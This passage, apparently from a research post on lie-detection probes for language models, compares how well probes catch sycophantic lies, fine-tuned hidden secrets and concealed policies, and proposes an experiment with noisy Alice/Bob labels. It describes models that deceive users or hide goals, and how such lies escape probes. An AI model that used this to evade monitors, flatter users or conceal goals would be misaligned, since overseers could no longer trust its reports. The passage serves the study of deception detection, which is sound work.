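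*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found a similar divide in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes for each of five kinds of truth worked well on the other four but couldn't detect sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear.

The did-you-lie probe did worse when fine-tuning produced the gender secret (AUROC about 0.83) than when prompts did (0.90 to 0.93). Cooney and colleagues attribute the drop to the fine-tuning, since the behaviour was otherwise the same. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* likewise found that truth probes transferred to sycophancy better in base models than in chat models, which suggests that ordinary post-training can separate one kind of falsehood from the rest. These results are another reason to keep the cheap-label training brief.

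Wrong labels, like those in the bioweapon setting, lower a good probe's score. Keeping only lies that the model reveals in its reasoning probably makes detection look easier than it is. The Alice and Bob design avoids both problems by taking its labels from known facts, which is a major advantage.

How much the test differs from the probe's training data probably matters at least as much. Mallen and colleagues changed the name and the difficulty but kept the task the same. The did-you-lie probe was trained on lies about which country a city is in and then had to detect a concealed policy on animal welfare. Even a change of format can cause problems. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found that a probe trained on bare factual statements can struggle when the same model is holding a conversation. Hollinsworth and colleagues greatly reduced the difference between training and test by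 using very varied data, but they used over three thousand times as many labels as the 50 audits.

A false verdict on a program is more like Bob's errors than like the denial of a hidden goal, because it concerns something outside the model. The audits would also come from the same task. We might therefore expect results closer to those of Mallen and colleagues. But their models were also trained to answer truthfully when the prompt named Alice. A model fine-tuned on hurried reviews has no such cue in its prompt, and it may rely on the reviewers' rule even for programs it classifies correctly.

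Mallen and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and propose experiments in which nothing in the prompt indicates whether a label is reliable. Their datasets would make such an experiment fairly simple. Researchers could train a model on Bob's labels alone, fit a probe to 50 easy questions that Bob gets right, and test the probe on hard questions that he gets wrong.
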